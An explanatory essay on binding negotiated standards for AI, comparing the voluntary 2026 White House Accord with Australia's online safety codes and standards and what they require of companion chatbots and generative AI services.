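# Binding Standards for AI Behaviour Negotiated with Developers

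## What is a binding negotiated standard, and what can it require of an AI system?

A binding negotiated standard is a rule that the firms it will govern draft themselves or negotiate with a government, and that takes legal effect once a public authority accepts it. For example, such a standard could prohibit companion chatbots, which are artificial intelligence (AI) programs that act as a user's friend or romantic partner, from producing sexual content for children. Few would object to that principle, but people disagree about the exact wording and who gets to choose it.

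A legislature could put the rule in a statute, which would carry the authority of elected members and be enforceable in court. But such a short rule would leave open how sure the company must be that a user is a child, whether a frank answer about contraception counts as sexual content, and whether one bad reply in ten million is a breach. A regulator could answer those questions in detailed rules if the legislature had given it the power, though its staff would have to learn how the products work largely from the companies that make them. An industry association could also write the rule. Its members already know what their filters catch and miss, but they have a reason to prefer wording that their existing products satisfy. A single company could add the rule to its usage policy and remove it at any time.

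A negotiated standard sits between a company policy and a statute. Industry writes most of the text and a public authority gives it legal force, an arrangement lawyers call co-regulation. The legal effect varies by jurisdiction. Australia regulates online safety through industry codes that already bind AI chatbots, and its regulator can enforce the codes themselves. The European Union has a looser version, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code) of July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with a separate law, the EU's AI Act.

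Regimes of this kind combine negotiated drafting, a deadline with a backstop, and enforcement triggered by complaints. Negotiation draws on the companies' knowledge of what is feasible, but on its own it also rewards delay, because no rule applies until a text is agreed. The regime therefore sets a deadline and a backstop, which is the rule or power that applies if the talks fail. A company that dislikes a draft then has to compare it with what the regulator would impose, rather than with having no rule. Enforcement relies on complaints because no regulator can read millions of private conversations. The regulator investigates when a parent, a competitor or a researcher brings evidence that a chatbot has broken the rule.

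### Several meanings of "standard"

The word "standard" has different meanings in different legal systems. Under Australian law, an industry association drafts an industry code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registers it. If industry has not produced an acceptable code, the Commissioner writes an industry standard. A negotiated standard in the general sense therefore corresponds to an Australian industry code.

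In EU law, a harmonised standard is a technical document that a private standardisation body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Hadfield and Clark (2023) write in *Regulatory Markets* that under the AI Act, then still a proposal, a company that complies with the harmonised standard counts as complying with the Act. The GPAI Code has a related function but is a separate kind of instrument. Engineers use "standard" more broadly, for a specification or method published by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Both bodies had begun to publish standards on AI by 2021.

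### A pledge for comparison: the White House Accord

Most early attempts to govern AI were pledges and principles with no legal force. Hadfield and Clark cite Gutierrez and Marchant's count of 634 "soft law" programmes as of 2019, which set expectations that governments cannot directly enforce. The most prominent recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. It is a good comparison with binding standards because it deals with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, and a head of government signed it.

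President Trump's co-signatories, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Their companies promised four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

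- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
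- An independent committee of the board receives the reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and sees that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the one-page document creates no federal requirement, imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets up no government certification. The promise of an outside auditor is probably the most substantial of the four, but the text doesn't specify who qualifies as independent, what methods the auditor should use, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The company can choose and pay the auditor.

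The White House added some dates on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards for their controls ("standards" here means rules that a company sets for itself), and they would "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. The reported statement attached no penalty to any of this. The Accord therefore has target dates and terms that the companies accepted, but no rule takes effect if they miss a date, and there is no supervising agency responsible for hearing complaints.

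The Accord may have more force than this suggests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the Accord, notes that a public promise could allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to punish a company that breaks it. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices by comparing what a business tells its users with what it does, according to Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does*. MoviePass, for instance, advertised a subscription that let customers see one film a day. The FTC alleged that the company then invalidated the passwords of 75,000 heavy users, on the pretext of "suspicious activity". Settlements in such cases have run to tens of millions of dollars, sometimes $100 million or more, and the resulting orders can force a company to change its operations and report to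 the FTC afterwards. An AI company that announced an external audit and never hired an auditor would be in a somewhat similar position to MoviePass, because it too would have failed to do what it advertised.

That seems right, but a safety pledge is harder to enforce than a cinema subscription. Anyone can check whether a subscriber gets one film a day, but "robust internal controls" are much harder to verify, and the Cato Institute itself asks which agency or document would settle whether a company's controls are robust. The December dates help somewhat, because whether a company has hired an auditor is a yes-or-no question. Even so, the FTC would be holding companies to wording they had agreed to, and they could make that wording vaguer next time. It would also have no promise to enforce against a new developer that never signed.

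It is also unclear whether the FTC wants to try. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an FTC investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability law applies to AI. The Force coordinates federal policy and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), must deliver a report within 120 days. It does not supervise the Accord as a regulator would supervise a code.

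### Behaviour, process and disclosure

Whoever writes a rule for an AI developer also has to decide what kind of requirement to set. The chatbot rule is a behavioural requirement, which concerns what the system does or refuses to do. A process requirement concerns the developer's procedures. To address the same worry, it might oblige the company to test each new version of the chatbot with accounts that imitate children, and to keep the results. A disclosure requirement obliges the company to share information, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, or publishing how many reports of sexual content involving minors it received in a year.

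The Accord is almost entirely about process. Its controls are partly meant to stop models from hacking into other people's systems, but the companies promised only the controls, so a company whose model broke into a stranger's network could still maintain that it had kept its word. The Accord is typical in this respect. Hadfield and Clark found that, at the end of 2022, nearly every approach to AI regulation, mandatory or voluntary, was "management-based", in which the firm assesses the risks its business creates and draws up its own plan for managing them.

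Regulators have a practical reason to favour requirements on process and disclosure, which are easier to check than requirements on behaviour. An inspector can ask the company for its test results, and anyone can open the chatbot and look for the required notice. Checking behaviour means establishing what the model will do across all the situations in which people use it, which is very difficult for current AI systems.

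Hadfield and Clark explain the difficulty by comparing a machine-learning model with an engine. An engine's designer intends a spark to ignite fuel, the fuel to move a piston and the piston to turn gears, and tests can confirm that it works that way. Developers of a model supply data and a statistical objective, and the training process, rather than a person, produces the final software, which may contain billions of adjustable numbers. The gap between intended and actual behaviour then grows for two reasons. People want these systems for problems that humans cannot solve, so a human checker may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. The systems are also general, so their makers cannot anticipate every use, let alone test it.

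The bigger obstacle for the chatbot rule is making it hold across all conversations, since a person can recognise sexual content easily enough. A child might reach such content through role-play, slang, a second language or a conversation that drifts over two weeks, and the company may not know that the user is a child.

One saved conversation can prove that an AI system broke a behavioural rule, but no number of clean conversations can prove that it never will. This makes behavioural rules hard to draft. If a rule is absolute, every developer will probably break it sooner or later, and the regulator will have to decide which breaches to ignore. If it requires only reasonable steps, the dispute shifts to the company's process, and a company can follow every procedure and still release a chatbot that fails a child.

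### The case for letting industry write the detail, and the case against

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn what the public wants into workable legal requirements. Industry bodies have more of that knowledge but no democratic authority, and many of the decisions involved are not technical. Their argument relies more on reasoning about institutions than on data. Both were also close to the industry, with Hadfield listing an affiliation with OpenAI at the time and Clark one with Anthropic.

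One example of the shortage of technical knowledge came after the Accord, when House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House AI task force report, as Duball recounts. Johnson had a motive to say this, because he was defending a decision not to legislate, but a statute that named particular filters or tests could also become obsolete. The commentary on Mondaq also argues for flexibility, because a duty to have effective controls and to have outsiders test them may outlast a rule about how to build a model.

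The chatbot rule shows the objection about authority most clearly. If the company estimates users' ages from their writing, setting the system to identify more children will also wrongly restrict more adults. It could demand identity documents instead, but that would reduce everyone's privacy. Engineers can measure these trade-offs, but engineering can't determine how many adults it is acceptable to inconvenience for each child protected. Hadfield and Clark argue that societies normally make such choices through law and politics that answer to citizens. An industry association answers to its members, and perhaps not equally to all of them. The Cato Institute, which is generally sceptical of regulation, complains that smaller companies had no part in the negotiations when the large ones agreed the Accord.

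Under a negotiated standard, companies propose rules and a public authority with a legal mandate accepts or refuses them. This is meant to use the industry's knowledge without handing over the decision. (Hadfield and Clark prefer another design, in which companies must buy oversight from licensed private regulators.) But judging a draft also takes technical knowledge. If the companies offer an age check that misses one child in ten, the official has to work out whether that is the best anyone can do or just the cheapest option that seems acceptable. The companies probably know, but the official may not. Having companies write the draft therefore makes the authority's technical problem smaller, but the problem remains at the approval stage. The power to refuse a draft is also only as useful as the rule that would apply in its place.

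## How does a legislated deadline turn negotiation into binding rules?

Since 2022 Australia has negotiated two sets of online safety codes this way. The first covered child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The second covered children's exposure to pornography, high-impact violence, and material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Both rounds produced rules that the eSafety Commissioner can enforce. The Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* (2021) set deadlines for the first rules, but the industry and the Commissioner missed them by many months, with no legal consequence. The Commissioner's power to write the rules instead of the industry seems to have mattered more than the deadlines.

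### The procedure in Division 7

Division 7 of Part 9 of the Act sets out the drafting procedure. Parliament has raised the penalties since 2021, but the eSafety Commissioner's mid-2025 *eSafety statement regarding industry codes and standards* describes the same basic procedure.

Section 135 divides the online industry into eight groups, including social media services, search engines, app stores, hosting companies and internet service providers. Another group, "relevant electronic services", roughly covers services that let users message each other, such as email, online games and dating sites. "Designated internet services" covers most other websites and apps, including file storage. AI chatbots have no group of their own and generally count as designated internet services, according to Mondaq's *Digital Duty Of Care* (2026).

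Under section 137, Parliament "intends" that industry associations should draft the codes. An association qualifies if the Commissioner is satisfied that it represents one of the eight groups. Its code then applies to every company in the group, including those that never joined the association and those that opposed the text.

An association can draft a code on its own initiative, or the Commissioner can request one under section 141. The request must be a written notice that lists the matters the code must deal with and allows the association at least 120 days. The Commissioner may extend that period and set interim targets, such as a preliminary draft within 60 days. If a group has no association, the Commissioner can publish a notice inviting it to form one, and must then allow at least 60 days for it to do so.

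The association must publish its draft and invite comments from the public and from companies in the group, allowing each at least 30 days. It must consider comments that arrive in time. It must also consult the Commissioner during drafting, so the Commissioner has usually seen much of the text before the formal decision.

That decision depends on a test in section 140, which requires the Commissioner to be satisfied that the code provides "appropriate community safeguards" on any matter of substantial relevance to the community. Division 7 does not define the phrase, so a reasonable person could call a code's safeguards appropriate whether it lets a companion chatbot ask users to type in a date of birth or requires it to check an identity document. If the draft passes, the Commissioner may add it to a public register, which makes it enforceable.

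Under section 145, the Commissioner may write an industry standard if the association ignores the notice, misses an interim target, or produces a draft that lacks appropriate safeguards on any matter in the notice. The Commissioner may also write one after refusing to register the code. Once a code has been registered for 180 days, the Commissioner can tell the association to fix deficiencies in it, and can write a standard if the association doesn't. Before making any standard, the Commissioner must publish a draft and take comments for at least 30 days. A standard overrides a code wherever the two conflict.

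Elected politicians have more control over standards, which the Commissioner writes, than over codes, which the industry writes. A standard is a legislative instrument, so either house of Parliament can cancel it by disallowing it. The Minister can also direct the Commissioner in writing on how to use the power to make standards. Parliament cannot disallow a code. A Senate committee examined the search engine code from the second round, but it could only make recommendations. One recommendation was that the government legislate a "digital duty of care" for online platforms, and the Australian Government (2026) agreed in its reply.

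It is odd that rules companies write for themselves get less parliamentary scrutiny than rules written by a public official. Disallowance protects companies from a regulator who goes too far, but it doesn't help a parent who thinks a registered code is too weak.

### The dates in section 137

Parliament intended the Commissioner to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that each of the eight groups had a registered code within six months of the Division's commencement, or a registered standard within twelve. The Act commenced on 23 January 2022, so the two dates were 23 July 2022 and 23 January 2023. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety Act Fact sheet* (2021) also told the public to expect the industry to develop its codes within a year of the Act receiving Royal Assent on 23 July 2021.

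Six months was very tight. An association had at least 120 days to answer a notice, which left about two months for the Commissioner to issue the notice, judge the draft, ask for changes and register the result. Preparatory talks had begun in mid-2021, but any serious disagreement would still have used up the time.

No rule takes effect automatically under Division 7 when one of these dates passes. The Commissioner also complies with section 137 by making reasonable efforts, even if they fail. The date in the Commissioner's notice matters more in practice, because if an association misses it, the Commissioner may write a standard that applies to the association's members. However, the Commissioner may extend that date and is not required to write a standard.

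### The first round, 2022 to 2024

Both statutory dates passed without a registered code or standard. The industry associations published a set of drafts on 22 February 2023, the Commissioner replied with preliminary concerns, and the associations submitted revised versions on 31 March. In June 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, announced her decisions on all eight:

| Draft code | Decision in June 2023 |
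|---|---|
| Social media, internet service providers, app stores, hosting, equipment | Register |
| Search engines | Wait for a revised draft within four weeks |
| Designated internet services | Refuse, and write a standard |
| Relevant electronic services | Refuse, and write a standard |

The five successful codes were registered almost eleven months later than Parliament had intended, and they took effect six months after that, nearly two years after the Act commenced. The standards came later still. More than four months after they should have been registered, Inman Grant announced that she would start writing them, and she made them in 2024. HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025), a law firm's table of the Australian rules, lists both the codes and the standards as law.

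The refusals changed the text. Inman Grant objected that the code for designated internet services did not require file and photo storage services, such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive, to detect known child sexual abuse material. "Known" material means images and videos that the authorities have already identified, which software can recognise by comparing files with a database. The code for relevant electronic services left out the same requirement for email and some partially encrypted messaging. She called these requirements "non-negotiable", and the 2024 standards included a duty to detect known material. They made exceptions where detection is not technically feasible or reasonably practicable, which gave the industry some protection against having to do what it said it couldn't.

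While the industry and the regulator were negotiating the search engine code, search companies announced that they were building generative AI into their products, and Inman Grant concluded that the draft was no longer fit for purpose. She registered a revised version later that year. A negotiated text can become outdated before anyone has to obey it, and this problem would be much greater with frontier models. The case also shows that companies can redraft quickly when the regulator names a specific gap and sets a short deadline.

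It is harder to say how much the threat of a standard improved the five codes that passed. Inman Grant commended the industry for "significant amendments" after her feedback in February. The associations made them in about five weeks, after more than a year without a registrable text. The timing suggests that they made concessions when refusal was close. However, "significant" is the regulator's own description, and she had some reason to present the codes she accepted as a success.

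### The second round, 2024 to 2025

In July 2024 the Commissioner sent the associations notices requesting a second set of codes and published a position paper on them. The dates in section 137 had long passed, so she set the only deadlines for this round.

A steering group of industry associations, representing companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, wrote the drafts. It held a public consultation in October and November 2024, along with roundtable meetings. In April 2025 the Commissioner raised objections and gave the industry until 20 May 2025 to answer them. She registered three codes on 27 June 2025, covering search engines, hosting services and internet service providers, and the other six on 9 September, according to Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content*. The two batches took effect on 27 December 2025 and 9 March 2026, the second about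 twenty months after the notices.

She registered all nine codes in this round and wrote no standards. One plausible explanation is that the associations offered more because the refusals of 2023 had shown them that she would use section 145, but the evidence for it is thin. The associations also had practice by then, and a position paper that set out what the regulator wanted. She had just spent a year writing two standards, so she might also have been more willing to accept an imperfect code. The number of registrations doesn't show whether the industry had become more cooperative or the regulator more lenient.

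### Why a backstop changes what companies will accept

With a backstop in place, a company should accept any code that costs it less than the rule it expects if talks fail. The expected cost of that rule depends on how likely the regulator is to act and how long the regulator would take.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a chatbot company plans five years ahead, and that the regulator's preferred standard would cost it $10 million a year. If the talks fail, the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the regulator will write the standard and that it will survive any challenge in parliament. Writing it would take two years, during which the company would follow no rule, so the standard would apply for three of the five years. The expected cost of letting the talks fail is:

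0.8 × $10 million × 3 years = $24 million

Spread over five years, that comes to $4.8 million a year. The company should accept a code that starts immediately if it costs less than this, and refuse one that costs more. This limit is less than half the cost of the regulator's standard, even though the company thinks the regulator will probably act.

Delay can also be worth more than the compliance costs it saves. A companion chatbot that spends two years without age checks might attract users who stay after the checks arrive. If the company expects to gain an extra $12 million this way, the expected cost of failed talks falls from $24 million to $12 million, and the most it should accept falls to $2.4 million a year. In general, the limit is

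(*p* × *S* × (*T* − *d*) − *V*) ÷ *T*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator acts, *S* is the yearly cost of the standard, *T* is the number of years the company plans ahead, *d* is the number of years it takes to write the standard, and *V* is the extra gain from delay. The calculation leaves out interest, legal fees and damage to the company's reputation.

| Chance that the regulator acts | Time to write the standard | Extra gain from delay | Most expensive code worth accepting |
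|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 years | none | $4.8 million a year |
| 40% | 2 years | none | $2.4 million a year |
| 80% | 6 months | none | $7.2 million a year |
| 80% | 2 years | $12 million | $2.4 million a year |
| 100% | no delay | none | $10 million a year |

In this example, cutting the drafting time from two years to six months raises the limit by half. A regulator that wants a better code could therefore start drafting its own standard during the talks. Under Division 7 the Commissioner can't make a standard until one of the triggers in section 145 has occurred, but preparing the text early would still shorten the wait.

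Several features of the Australian system weaken the threat, including the Commissioner's discretion not to act, the Minister's power to give directions, and the possibility of disallowance. A company with good political connections may reasonably put the chance of a standard well below 100%. Delay is also likely to be valuable to a frontier developer, because in two years it can release several new models and build a large user base.

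The Act as passed in 2021 gave companies another reason to prefer a code to a standard that cost the same. A company that broke a standard was liable to a penalty straight away, but one that broke a code was liable only if it then disobeyed the Commissioner's direction to comply.

The regulator faces a similar calculation. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, it cares only about the total protection children receive over the five years. The standard has an 80% chance of giving full protection for three years, which is equivalent to an expected 2.4 years. A code that started immediately would match that if it gave 48% as much protection for all five years. The regulator would therefore do better to accept a code somewhat more than half as strong as the rule it wants.

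If the cost of a rule always rose in proportion to the protection it gave, there would be almost nothing to negotiate about. A code giving 48% of the protection, at $4.8 million a year, would be the only one that both the company could afford and the regulator would accept. Both sides could gain if the company knows a cheaper method. For example, it might be able to provide 60% of the protection for $4 million a year. Over five years, the company would pay $20 million instead of an expected $24 million, and children would get the equivalent of three years of full protection instead of 2.4. This is the best economic argument for letting industry draft the code. However, the company could keep quiet about the cheaper method and claim that 60% would cost $9 million, and the regulator might not be able to tell.

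The Commissioner can't legally register a weak code merely because it would arrive sooner, since the code must provide appropriate safeguards. But "appropriate" is undefined, so a Commissioner facing two years of drafting could accept a weaker code without clearly breaking the law. The refusals of 2023 are good evidence that Inman Grant did not always do so. She insisted on the detection of known abuse material, even though the services concerned would have no binding rule on it until the standards were ready.

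The example also treats the industry as one company, but an association negotiates for many members whose costs differ. A storage company that already scans files for abuse material would lose little from a rule requiring such scans, and might even want its competitors to bear the same expense. The members with the most to lose have the strongest reason to help draft the industry's text, so it may well reflect their position more than the average member's.

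### The independent review and the end of the codes

The Act required an independent review of how it was working, and the government brought that review forward. Delia Rickard gave her report, *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (Rickard, 2024), to the Minister on 31 October 2024, between the two rounds' final decisions. The government tabled it in Parliament on 4 February 2025. It made 67 recommendations, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

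The Australian Government's *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* summarises the findings. The existing approach, which included enforceable codes and standards, had "delivered important protections" but was "no longer sufficient" for the scale and complexity of online harms. Rickard recommended a general duty of care that would require services to look for and prevent foreseeable risks, as the United Kingdom and the European Union already did. The summary's main criticism is that the rules concentrated on removing harmful material, whereas Rickard wanted companies to manage the risks that their own systems create. The government wrote the summary while making the case for a new law, so it had a reason to emphasise the old system's failings, though it did credit the codes with some success.

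*How outdated approaches to regulation harm children and young people*, by the advocacy group Reset.Tech Australia, attacks industry drafting much more directly, calling co-regulation "self-regulation in all but name". In a poll it reports, only 21% of adults trusted the social media industry to write its own codes, and most said they would prefer independent regulators to write them. The group's description goes too far, because under self-regulation nobody could have refused the two codes in 2023. The poll measures trust and can't show whether the codes were any good. But it does matter to the question of authority, since a rule about what chatbots may say to children needs some public acceptance, and few people seem to want companies to write it.

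The Australian Government sided with Rickard on the duty of care, and said in its April 2026 response that it would implement or further consider 64 of her 67 recommendations. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, as WSOC-TV's *Australia passes online safety law* reports. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), repealed all of Division 7, and Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) describes the final law as superseding the industry codes. The law takes effect in a year, so the codes should keep binding companies until at least late November 2027.

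Legislation was no faster than negotiation. The duty will take effect about three years after Rickard delivered her report, whereas the first codes took effect within two years of the Act's commencement and the second set within about twenty months of the notices. The duty is also much less specific than the codes. The September draft requires companies to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". Jennifer Duxbury of DIGI, an industry group for internet companies, complained that the law was "too vague" for businesses to know how to comply, according to Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). DIGI opposed the law's approach and had an interest in calling it vague, but somebody will still have to work out what a general duty means for a particular product. Under the September draft, the Commissioner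 could publish guidelines to help companies meet the duty, and industry associations would lose their formal role in writing the rules.

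## What do Australia's codes require of AI services, and have they changed them?

AI services in Australia mainly have to follow the Commissioner's 2024 standard on illegal material and the industry's code on age-restricted material, which took effect in March 2026. The Digital Duty of Care could replace both in December 2027, according to Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026).

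Since late 2025, some companion chatbots have added age checks or left Australia. So have several "nudify" services, which use AI to turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. There is much less evidence that the rules have changed what a chatbot says to users who can still access it.

### Which AI services the rules cover

The *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), made by the Commissioner's office, known as eSafety, created a category for "high impact" generative AI. It covers services that let users produce material with a machine-learning model, if that material could include explicit pornography or anything that Australia's classification system would refuse to rate. A service is exempt if its controls make this risk "immaterial", but the standard gives no figure for that threshold. The exemption gives companies a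 good reason to install strong filters, though each company initially decides whether its own are strong enough. The provider of a general-purpose assistant could plausibly claim the exemption, at least until somebody publishes a reliable way around the assistant's filters.

Websites where people upload and share AI models, such as Hugging Face, have their own category, "model distribution platform". A company that supplies a trained model for other businesses to build into their products normally counts as an "enterprise" service, which is in the lowest risk tier. It has to give the Commissioner certain information but has none of the duties to prevent illegal output. If a companion app rents its model from a frontier developer, those duties therefore fall mainly on the app's owner. According to a note to the standard, the owner may not be able to see or control everything the model does,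 but is expected to use whatever other safeguards are available.

eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), the text in force since March 2026, has a similar category for generative AI and gives companion chatbots as an example. It restricts five kinds of material: online pornography, other high-impact sexual material, material about self-harm, high-impact violence, and instructions for violence. Companion chatbots built into social media and messaging apps fall under parallel rules in other codes. Inman Grant had pressed the industry to add those rules in June 2025, according to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025).

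### What the rules require

The main duties for AI services are a mixture of behaviour, process and disclosure:

| Source | Who must comply | Duty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 standard | High impact generative AI | "Prevent generative AI features from being used to generate" child exploitation or pro-terror material | Behavioural |
| 2024 standard | High impact generative AI | "Regularly review and test models" for this risk, then adjust them | Process |
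| 2024 standard | High impact generative AI | Warn users who look for child abuse images that this may be a crime | Disclosure |
| 2024 standard | Model platforms | Make uploaders take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" of such use | Process |
| 2026 code | Generative AI with a high risk | Check ages "before providing access" to the service or to restricted material | Process |
| 2026 code | Generative AI with a moderate risk | Either check ages or "prevent the service from being used to generate" restricted material | Process or behavioural |
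| 2026 code | Generative AI with a high risk | Tell users how to reach services offering "counselling and support" | Disclosure |
| 2026 code | Generative AI with a high or moderate risk | Tell eSafety about changes that significantly affect the risk to children | Disclosure |

Even the behavioural duties apply to a company's systems. A company must "implement systems, processes and technologies" that prevent child exploitation material, and the code has almost the same wording for restricted material. A company could therefore argue that it had complied even if its chatbot gave one bad reply. Neither text specifies how many failures amount to a breach.

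The 2024 standard also covers part of development, because a generative AI company must be able to detect child sexual abuse material automatically in its training data, as well as in prompts and outputs. Other online services generally have to assess their risks before they launch, but high impact generative AI services and model platforms don't, because their own list of duties applies automatically. However, they must assess the risk before making a material change to the service, unless the change won't increase it. Switching to a much more capable model would presumably count as a material change.

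The 2026 code relies much more heavily on risk assessment. The company rates the risk that Australian children will generate each of the five kinds of material as high, moderate or low. It must record its method and reasons, and consider factors such as its users' ages. A service whose main purpose is to produce one of the five kinds is automatically high risk for that kind. A low rating frees the company from all the code's specific duties on generating that material, which gives it an incentive to rate the risk as low.

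The Commissioner can ask for the rating and the reasons behind it. She can also request a report on compliance, but no company has to submit one before 9 March 2027, or more than once in twelve months. If the duty of care replaces the code in December 2027, each company will probably submit one report at most. When a company tells eSafety about a change to its service, it may leave out anything confidential, which for a frontier developer could include most of what a regulator would want to know about a new model.

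### One chatbot and a 14-year-old

Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot that allows erotic role-play and is popular with teenagers. The chatbot's filters leave a material risk of explicit output, so it counts as high impact generative AI. The company rates the risk that children will generate sexual material as high and the risk that they will generate self-harm material as moderate.

For sexual material, the company must check users' ages where this is "technically feasible and reasonably practicable". Accepted methods include photo identification, facial age estimation and credit card checks. eSafety explained that the codes introduced age checks because typing in a date of birth doesn't work. The company can block a 14-year-old altogether or let her use a version that won't produce sexual material.

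If the check wrongly passes her as an adult and she starts a sexual conversation, the high-risk tier does not require the chatbot to stop. The company must test and monitor its age checks, but it has no separate duty under this tier to prevent the output, which is legal for adults. The code's strictest tier therefore regulates who may use the chatbot, while the moderate tier gives companies the option of controlling what it produces.

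The 2024 standard might still apply. It defines child sexual exploitation material to include exploitative or offensive descriptions of a person who "is, appears to be or is described as a child". If the girl tells the chatbot that she is 14 and it continues a sexual role-play about her, the conversation could plausibly meet that definition, though a court might consider how explicit it was. If it did, the company would need systems to prevent such conversations, whatever the result of its age check.

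Now suppose she tells the chatbot she wants to hurt herself. With a moderate rating for self-harm, the company can either check ages or prevent the chatbot from producing restricted material. The restriction is aimed at material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. If the company chose prevention, the chatbot would be producing restricted material if it urged her to hurt herself, but not if it changed the subject.

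A company with a high rating for any of the five kinds of material must set up a place on its service, or reachable from it, that explains how to contact counselling services. This is weaker than Inman Grant's description of the codes as requiring chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information. Non-binding guidance suggests pop-up notices, but a page in the settings menu might be enough. Our company has this duty only because of its high rating for sexual material. If it had rated every risk as moderate, this code would not require it to direct the girl to a counsellor. The search engine code is stricter, because search companies must show crisis information to a user who looks for self-harm material.

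### The four companion services

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It asked how they had protected children between July and September, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The notices concerned the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, which are separate from the codes. The 2026 code was not yet in force, so the answers are a useful baseline for judging it.

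eSafety published a report on the answers in March 2026. None of the four had robust age checks, and all relied on app store ratings or on users stating their own age. The other findings varied:

| Service | Other failings in July to September 2025 | Changes reported by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | None named in eSafety's summary | Added age checks for Australian users and removed chat for under-18s |
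| Nomi | Did not refer users to crisis support; had no dedicated safety staff; did not monitor or attack-test all its models | Promised further age checks |
| Chai | Did not refer users to crisis support; did not check the outputs of all its models | Restricted free chat, so that users need a paid subscription |
| Chub AI | Did not refer users to crisis support; had no dedicated safety staff; did not monitor or attack-test all its models | Blocked access from Australia |

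Chai told eSafety that it had made or intended to make other improvements, including redirecting prompts linked to certain harms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research (Chai) compliance* (2026).

Character.AI's changes are the best evidence of improvement, because they combine an age check with a limit on what children can do. Chub AI's withdrawal protects Australian children who don't get around the block, but it also removes the service for adults. A subscription is a weaker safeguard, because a teenager may be able to pay. Nomi had only promised to make changes.

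It is hard to say how much of this the code caused. The companies knew in October 2025 that the code would bind them in March, and they also knew that the regulator was about to publish their answers. They may also have had reasons to change that came from other countries. The timing is consistent with the code having some effect, but a questionnaire followed by public criticism might have achieved much the same without it.

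The findings also rest on what the companies told eSafety, and don't show how often a 14-year-old still gets past the new checks. In November 2026, Inman Grant argued that company policies and assurances can't establish whether safeguards work, and called for powers to examine AI systems independently, as Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports.

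The notices also did not cover the AI services that children use most. In an eSafety survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI companion or an AI assistant, but only 8% had used a companion, which the regulator estimates is about 200,000 children. If assistants become more like companions, as Inman Grant thinks they are starting to, the larger risk may come from products whose owners can argue that their filters exempt them.

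### Enforcement against AI services

eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, as it stood in mid-November 2026, listed three formal actions that clearly concerned AI services. All three were against nudify services. The list included no court case against an AI service, and no action against a service identified as a companion chatbot. (A further action on 6 November, against an unnamed service that had failed to assess its risks, came under the code for messaging and gaming services, and the entry doesn't say whether AI was involved.)

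The first was a formal warning to a UK-based company in September 2025 for breaching the 2024 standard's duty to disrupt and deter child sexual exploitation material. Australians visited its services about 100,000 times a month, and people had used them to make sexual images of school students. In November the company blocked Australian users, as Cyber Daily's *UK-based 'nudify' app maker blocks Australian access* (2025) reports. The services later returned under a new owner, with age checks.

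eSafety also went after the models behind such tools. Hugging Face changed its terms of use, and eSafety says that the company must now enforce the new terms whenever it learns of a breach. This duty has an unusual advantage for the regulator. If the Commissioner took a platform to court for failing to enforce such terms, the platform would have to produce evidence of what it had done and why that was appropriate.

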